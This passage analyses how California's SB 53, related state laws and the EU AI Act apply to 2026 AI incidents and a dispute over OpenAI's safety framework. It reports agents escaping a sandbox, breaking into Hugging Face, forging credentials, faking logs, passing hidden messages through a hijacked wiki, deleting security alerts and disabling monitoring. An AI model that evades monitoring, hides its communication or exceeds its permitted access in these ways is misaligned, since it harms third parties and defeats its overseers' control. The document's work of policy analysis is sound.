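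The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force. A narrow ruling for xAI would affect only training data, but a broad one could endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July. The law's supporters quoted there thought xAI would probably lose.

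### How SB 53 might fare

The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling of 9 November 2026 may be a better guide to SB 53 than the fight over training data. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The risk reports would force companies to predict an uncertain future and express judgements on a politically contested subject within a framework set by the state. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, as National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes, so the law could still change.

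SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions are facts about a product, as are its test scores and whether outsiders took part in the testing. Requiring a company to publish these facts is like requiring it to report its own emissions, and a court would probably uphold the requirement. A summary of catastrophic risk is closer to a climate-risk report, because the company has to judge what might happen and how strangers might misuse its model. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to officials in confidence, so rulings about public reports apply less directly to them.

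California has a reasonable defence even for the risk summaries. Developers write their own frameworks and may reach any honest conclusion, whereas AB 587 required companies to address categories of speech that the state had chosen. The judges in *X Corp.* also suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing policies. The defence is weaker because SB 53 requires large developers to adopt a policy and specifies which catastrophic risks it must cover, so a challenger would argue that the state sets the framework.

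If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would need evidence that publication reduces danger. In the climate case, the state lost partly because it had not shown that the disputed reports would cut emissions. The judges also thought California could have restricted speech less by regulating emissions directly. The same reasoning would favour an AI law that makes companies test their models or keep dangerous ones off the market over one that makes them publish their opinions about risk. A state that chose disclosure as the lighter option could find it harder to defend under the First Amendment than safety standards.

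## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. California's SB 53 had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but state officials said this one did not qualify. The public learned of it first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI's voluntary statements.

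### When each company knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had turned off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it through a flaw in an internal software service. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and entered its systems using login credentials they found online and other security flaws.

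OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

OpenAI had seen warnings for weeks. In May, agents in ordinary training runs tried to get around the limits on their internet access and began leaving each other messages in the same software service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI shut down the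 compromised service, added protections and resumed its tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. New alerts on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

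OpenAI (2026) announced its role in a post on 21 July, which described the test and the attack but not the warnings of May and June. More details followed in a conference talk on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI released its 37-page technical report, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). The fullest account came 36 days after the first post.

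### Three categories that require harm

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared each category with what the public knew about the breach in July. Three of the categories require actual harm, and the breach did not cause enough to qualify.

The categories for compromised weights and loss of control do not cover the breach because nobody was physically hurt. Loss of control would otherwise be the most natural description, since the agents left their test environment and attacked a company unconnected to the test.

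The breach was the kind of event that could count as a realized catastrophic risk, because California's list of dangers includes unsupervised cyberattacks by a model, but it was far too small to qualify. Without mass casualties, the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. They also point out that officials would hear about a disaster of that size anyway, so they would learn little from a mandatory report about whether it had happened.

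### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The category covering deception of the developer was the only one that could have applied, because it does not require harm. An event must satisfy all of that category's several elements.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish the task. Later evidence points toward deception. The independent investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents also forged administrator credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. A court might have to decide whether using a forged credential to get past a computer system amounts to deceiving the company that runs it.

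The model must also use those techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's limits on internet access, so they clearly subverted its controls. It is less clear that they used deception to do so, because exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deceptive. The faked logs would also be relevant here if the agents used them to escape monitoring.

The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. By contrast, KQED describes an April test in which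 a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, and the exclusion would probably cover that escape, but Mythos then went further than the researcher had asked. The exclusion also can't cover everything OpenAI saw in May, because some of that behaviour occurred in training runs on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet.

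According to Arnold and Llerena, the hardest element to satisfy is the last, that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage somewhat, and a break-in that did limited harm is very different from one that kills dozens of people. A regulator who wanted a report could cite OpenAI's description of the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident", but an incident can be unprecedented without materially increasing the risk of a catastrophe.

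Arnold and Llerena therefore leave the question open, and the August evidence strengthens the case for reporting but does not settle it. Their main objection is that the category requires a company to know whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk has grown before it reports. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report to California would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the evidence about the faked logs was published. Officials need reports to find out both things, so it makes little sense to require proof of them first.

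Even a mandatory report could have omitted the most useful facts. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders asked in July, such as how strong the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. California's form doesn't require answers to any of these, so OpenAI could have lawfully filed a report that left out the alert of 27 June.

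### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's view doesn't bind a court or the Attorney General, who had announced his own investigation of the breach.

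The spokesperson's general point is reasonable, since an agency that watches for catastrophic risk gains nothing from hearing about a laptop stolen from an AI company's payroll office. The Hugging Face breach was different because OpenAI's models carried out the attack. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A law could require reports when a model breaks into a system and still leave out ordinary thefts.

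Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". With a reporting threshold this high, legislators can't easily tell a company that has had no reportable incidents from one that is hiding them.

### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' live systems, Hardwareluxx reports. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the incidents back to April. Meta disclosed similar escapes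 around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Two more OpenAI cases emerged in September. In one, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, mainly to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers discovered the takeover, and that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company said anything. In the other, independent security researchers reported that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. According to Euractiv, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

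| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public, and when | Delay until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 days from the start of the intrusion, or 10 for OpenAI's own account |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | Apparently late July | Anthropic, 30 July | Three months or more for the earliest |
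| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Weeks before confirming it | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | At least three months |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Not publicly known | Independent researchers, 11 September | About four months |

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or wiki incidents either. The quickest disclosure came from a victim with its own security team. Nobody watches a dormant wiki, which may explain why that incident stayed unknown for so long. These cases also can't show how common such incidents are. KQED pointed out in July that a developer's silence doesn't mean it has had no escapes, and Anthropic found its three escapes only because it looked back for them.

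### The same facts under the EU's rules

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied to it. If OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July, with updates and a final report to follow.

Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. EU officials received early notice of an attack by a San Francisco company, but California's law apparently did not entitle the state's own officials to early notice.

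Herbosch believes the Act itself required the report, but this is still disputed. OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report, because Article 55 applies to models on the EU market and the model mainly responsible for the breach was never released. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells. Agents running that model also executed code on a Hugging Face server and read private data, although they used a test version with fewer safeguards.

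It's also unclear whether copying four code repositories counts as "serious harm to property" under the Act. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition undefined or vague. No court has ruled on either question.

The wiki incident shows how a signatory might use the uncertainty. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no reporting deadline in the Code clearly applies. News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report about it but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, and suggested the company may be reading the duty narrowly. If OpenAI did file a report, the date matters because the Act requires reporting "without undue delay".

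### Reporting without proof of harm

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also add events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They reason that the states can require more reports because each report has to include so little. A legislature could keep the present narrow categories for incidents that require a long and expensive report.

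This would have covered the Hugging Face breach easily, but some of the new tests are as vague as the old ones. A compliance officer can't readily decide whether an event was "unexpected" enough, and a company could argue that it expects its models to misbehave sometimes. The tests work better as guidance for whoever drafts the rule. The rule could name events that staff can observe, such as a model entering a computer system that its developer had no permission to use. OpenAI would have known by 20 July that its agents had done this, without deciding whether they were deceptive.

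Near misses are harder to define. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and the Hugging Face breach followed several. If California had required a report within 15 days whenever a model got around the limits on its internet access, the internal team's observation around 26 May would have led to a report by about 10 June, a month before the attack. If OpenAI had counted from the alert of 27 June instead, the report would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June.

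An early report might still have changed nothing. The staff on call thought the test could continue, and they would probably have said so in the report. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to stop a test. Any benefit would have come from an official who asked why agents were leaving each other messages, or who had received a similar report from another company. OpenAI's technical report says that in early July the importance of those messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, so a second reader could have been useful.

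### Unreleased models and rulemaking

The breach also drew attention to models that a company has not released. SB 53's incident categories already cover these models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The breach did not have to be reported because it caused too little harm, not because one of the models was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena want more visibility into unreleased models because these models will often be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. They suggest regular reports on internal models, which would also let officials learn of worrying behaviour that never becomes an incident.

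They also want agencies to have a narrow power to make rules about incident reporting, which New York's new office has but Cal OES does not. An agency with this power could require reports of a new type of event after a surprise like the Hugging Face breach, and drop the requirement once officials understand that type of event well. A published rule that names particular events could give companies more certainty than they have now, when lawyers can't agree whether the best-known AI incident of the year was reportable. Companies may still object that their duties would keep changing. Arnold and Llerena would also let agencies investigate, because an agency often won't know which details it needs until something has gone wrong.

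### OpenAI's proposal

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for laws that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to California's SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

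The word "could" would bring in near misses, and the duty to monitor addresses a weakness in SB 53, whose deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident. But the trigger is narrow. It closely fits the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents bypassed another company's security and read private data. It would probably miss the wiki takeover, which doesn't seem to have involved confidential information. It would also miss an agent that attacked only its own developer's network, even though the Hugging Face breach began that way. The wording that Engadget quotes also doesn't state that companies must report the conduct they monitor for.

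Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, raises a different objection in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argues that monitoring is expensive and could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the protections may be needed anyway. California could meet much of this objection by applying the monitoring duty only to large developers, as it already does with safety frameworks. Start-ups that train no frontier models would be exempt in any case.

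OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature apparently did not act on it.

### Too many reports, or a reason not to look

A wider reporting duty could make the important reports hard to find. Earlier in 2026, METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks, so a rule that covered every unexpected shortcut would produce more reports than any state office could read. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. Anthropic's review, which found three break-ins in more than 140,000 test runs, suggests that a well-chosen trigger would keep the number of reports manageable. A rule limited to unauthorized access would have produced only those three reports, whereas a rule on cheating might have produced thousands. Companies could report less serious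 events in a periodic summary.

A harder problem is that a reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for incidents. Anthropic chose to search its old test runs. Under a wider rule, it would have had to report the three incidents it found, while a rival that never searched would have had none to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in risk assessments. If a company must report what an assessment finds but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

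They propose minimum requirements, and would let companies combine and anonymize some reports so that officials don't punish companies for finding problems. But nobody could use anonymous reports to hold a particular company to its promises, so they seem best suited to near misses, with named reports for actual break-ins. OpenAI's monitoring duty would also help, if the state can check whether the monitoring works. Reporting rules can't make up for a developer's failure to notice incidents, and outsiders brought both the wiki and RubyGems incidents to light.

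How quick and detailed a report needs to be also depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had different and even conflicting goals. A warning to other companies has to be quick, even if it leaves out details that a later study of causes would need. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when rapid reporting would interfere with the response to an incident, the company could send a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has resolved the incident. The EU's Code already works roughly this way.

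### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text the legislature passed in 2024 gives his view some support. It required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Neither category required injury or deception, and both describe the breach well.

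But under SB 1047, an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. This resembles the element of SB 53's deception category that Arnold and Llerena consider hardest to satisfy, and OpenAI could also have argued that a break-in that did limited damage didn't meet SB 1047's requirement. Wiener is probably right that the bill would have made it harder for a company to justify silence, but it's less certain that it would have compelled a report.

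Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, claims more broadly that SB 1047's audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. However, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehave in May, June and early July and still resumed the tests, so an audit would have had to improve the company's response to warnings as well as its software. Newsom's office replied to the critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but did not think the work was finished.

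## GPT-5.3-Codex and liability for false safety statements

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards it had promised in the framework for such a model. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law.

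### The words in dispute

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks from a High model alongside the matching safeguards. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The risk column describes a model that bypasses OpenAI's monitoring and so makes every other danger harder to control. According to the table, this could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

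The Midas Project's complaint argues that, under the safeguards column as written, OpenAI owed the safeguards because it rated the model High. OpenAI reads the two columns together. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording "ambiguous" and says the company meant to require the safeguards only for a High-rated model that also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI promises to make this explicit in a later version.

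OpenAI's reading is possible, because a safeguard is normally meant for the risk listed beside it. But the framework also lets OpenAI argue, in a report on its safeguards against misalignment, that the model can't act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in such a report, rather than using it as a reason not to write one. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

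The disputed entry concerns use inside the company, so the public release did not trigger it. For release, the framework required protection against misuse by customers, which the system card describes at length. The card also mentions a monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex, which suggests that OpenAI's staff used the model widely, though it gives no figures. That system reviewed the model's activity only after the fact, and OpenAI concedes in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. So if the framework required safeguards for internal use, OpenAI apparently didn't have them.

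### Whether the model was autonomous enough

If GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, OpenAI was in breach even on its own reading. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. The company has no robust test for the ability itself.

The results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, it found a key to the system that stored security alerts and deleted the alerts it had set off. US government testers saw it make progress on hard problems after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

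The Midas Project argues that OpenAI can't prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. In court, however, the Attorney General would have to prove the violation. The lack of a good test for autonomy could therefore help OpenAI, by making it harder to prove that the model was autonomous.

OpenAI also treated similar uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was that dangerous, but for autonomy it treated the absence of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguards.

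### Breaking a promise and making a false statement

SB 53 treats a large developer's failure to follow its framework and a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance as separate violations. It also bars developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The text reproduced by AGORA exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so an honest mistake does not excuse a large developer's failure to follow its framework.

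The table applies these rules to a developer whose framework promises an important test for help with biological weapons.

| What the developer does | What it says | Breaks its framework? | Makes an unlawful statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | Nothing about the test | Yes | No |
| Skips the test | That it ran the test, knowing this is false | Yes | Yes |
| Skips the test through a staff error | That it ran the test, after careful checks | Yes | No, because of the exception |
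| Runs the test and gets a bad result | That the model can't help with such weapons | No | Yes |

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. If the Midas Project's reading is right, that statement was wrong. OpenAI could still rely on the exception, and publishing its interpretation on the day of release helps show good faith, but the exception would not apply if the interpretation was unreasonable. Even if a court accepted the exception for the statement, it could still penalize OpenAI for the missing safeguards. The penalty depends on severity, and an honest mistake might reduce it.

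SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. This might make a judge less willing to let a company benefit from unclear wording in a document it wrote. However, the requirement applies to the statute, and no court has decided how to interpret a company's framework.

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

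### Why vague promises are hard to break

The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because the framework was unusually specific on that point. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether they do, and top management can reject its advice. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to show more than a high risk. He would probably need evidence that nobody made the judgement, or that nobody could honestly have made it. The promise of outside testing is similarly loose. It applies if OpenAI decides that a release deserves deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

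The framework also defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, so a danger that might kill 500 people could be catastrophic under the law without being severe under the framework. OpenAI wrote this version of the framework about five months before SB 53 became law, so the company can't have drafted it to avoid the law.

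*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the new framework is better than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment", because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If the Midas Project is right, that title is slightly too strong, because the framework did guarantee one kind of safeguard. OpenAI said in 2025 that its thresholds matched "specific operational commitments", and a court could use that description against the company.

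### Whether liability makes companies promise less

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking promises they chose to make, so a lawyer who only wanted to avoid penalties would advise a client to remove every firm commitment the Act doesn't require. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than that a company choose its own plan and be honest about it, and that the company can change the plan as needed. He meant that compliance should be easy, but the same freedom makes it easy for a company to weaken a plan that has become inconvenient.

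OpenAI's response to the ambiguity fits this prediction. It said it would rewrite the framework to make the narrower reading clear, but did not say it would add the disputed safeguards for every High model. If the rewrite counts as a material change, OpenAI must publish a justification.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the dispute began, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports, so Anthropic promised more disclosure but kept more freedom to continue development, as a company worried about liability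 might do.

That doesn't show that SB 53 caused the change. Competition explains it at least as well, and the old pledge could have exposed Anthropic to a penalty only if it was part of the framework the company published under the Act. OpenAI's framework, which predates the law, already let the company reduce its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival. Companies were therefore writing exceptions into their promises before California could penalize them for breaking them. A better test would be whether companies remove commitments that are easy to keep, since competition would give them no reason to do so.

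The law also limits how far a company can weaken its safety policy, which must still cover the ten required topics. The EU's Code calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers. A company that sells to hospitals or banks may also want firm promises to show its customers. Governor Newsom's proposed baseline standards would reduce the problem further, because a company couldn't avoid a state requirement by rewriting its own policy.

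### Other laws against misleading safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and the claim doesn't have to concern a catastrophe. If a developer advertised a privacy test it had never run, the FTC could bring a case even though SB 53 would not apply. But a first case usually ends in an order to stop, and civil penalties generally follow only if the company violates the order. A developer could also argue that few customers read safety frameworks, so a false sentence in one didn't affect what they bought.

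State consumer-protection laws work similarly but often allow penalties immediately. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, under a law that allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit makes ten claims, four of them for deceptive or unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. It concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children, so it would largely fall outside SB 53. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over similar harms, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

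Private parties can also enforce California's Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines a claim under the Unfair Competition Law with claims for negligence and a defective product. However, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so someone merely put at risk by a missing safeguard probably couldn't sue under that law.

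California can also influence OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. They told its board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this (MLex (2025) published the letter). California later reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed the restructuring. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect the mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

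An attorney general enforcing a charity's mission doesn't have to find a misled customer and can look at conduct the company never described in public. But a mission to benefit humanity is even vaguer than a safety framework. The agreement also binds only OpenAI, so it gives California no similar power over Google or xAI.

### The investigations of 2026

Most of the investigations that officials opened in 2026 concern incidents or harm to users rather than violations of developers' frameworks. In January, California Attorney General Bonta began investigating nonconsensual sexual images made with xAI's Grok, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that Florida opened a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's possible role in a fatal 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

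The Hugging Face breach led to further government scrutiny of OpenAI. On 4 August, several states' attorneys general sent the company a letter about the breach (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). California went furthest on the breach, where Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October and sued on 16 November.

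The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. It alleges that OpenAI described its tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

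The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach.

The allegations closely resemble the two wrongs SB 53 covers, breaking a policy and making a misleading statement, but the complaint's caption cites only older laws. One likely reason is that the Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and doesn't require a deception claim to concern catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that its assurances about ordinary test security had little to do with a catastrophe on the scale that law covers.

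The state's case will be strongest on claims that someone can check against records. If OpenAI said staff watched every test, logs and work schedules can show whether they did. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which two OpenAI leaders say they believe a future with widely distributed power is safer. A court would have trouble calling that statement false because it is an opinion about the future.

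According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were meant to address this kind of danger. OpenAI's report doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex posed that danger in February, but it makes the company's narrow reading look riskier.

### What the penalties amount to

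OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The table compares that figure with the maximum penalties in different laws.

| Law | Maximum | Share of $20 billion | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 0.0000125% | 4 seconds |
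| Florida's consumer-protection law | $10,000 per violation | 0.00005% | 16 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 3%, or $600 million | 11 days |

The EU figure is probably somewhat high for 2025. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, and OpenAI was growing quickly, so its actual turnover for the year would have been lower.

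A single SB 53 penalty is too small to deter a company of this size by itself. Suppose a new model would add 1% to OpenAI's revenue, or $200 million a year. Delaying it by a week to finish a promised safeguard would cost about $3.8 million, almost four times the maximum penalty. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be at most $100,000.

The penalty could change greatly depending on how a court counts violations. Nolan wrote that penalties might depend on how long a company fails to comply, but the Act mentions only severity. If a court counted each day as a violation, a year of non-compliance could cost $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue. The count matters even more under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants.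 If it instead counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, more than four times the EU fine.

A company risks more than the fine. The Midas Project's accusation reached the national press within five days of the release, without any official finding. A judgment that a developer had lied about safety could drive away customers, help other states sue and expose the developer to claims over its statements to investors. The robotaxi company Cruise lost far more than a fine after it gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash. These consequences depend on somebody discovering the false statement, which is difficult without audits or access to internal records.

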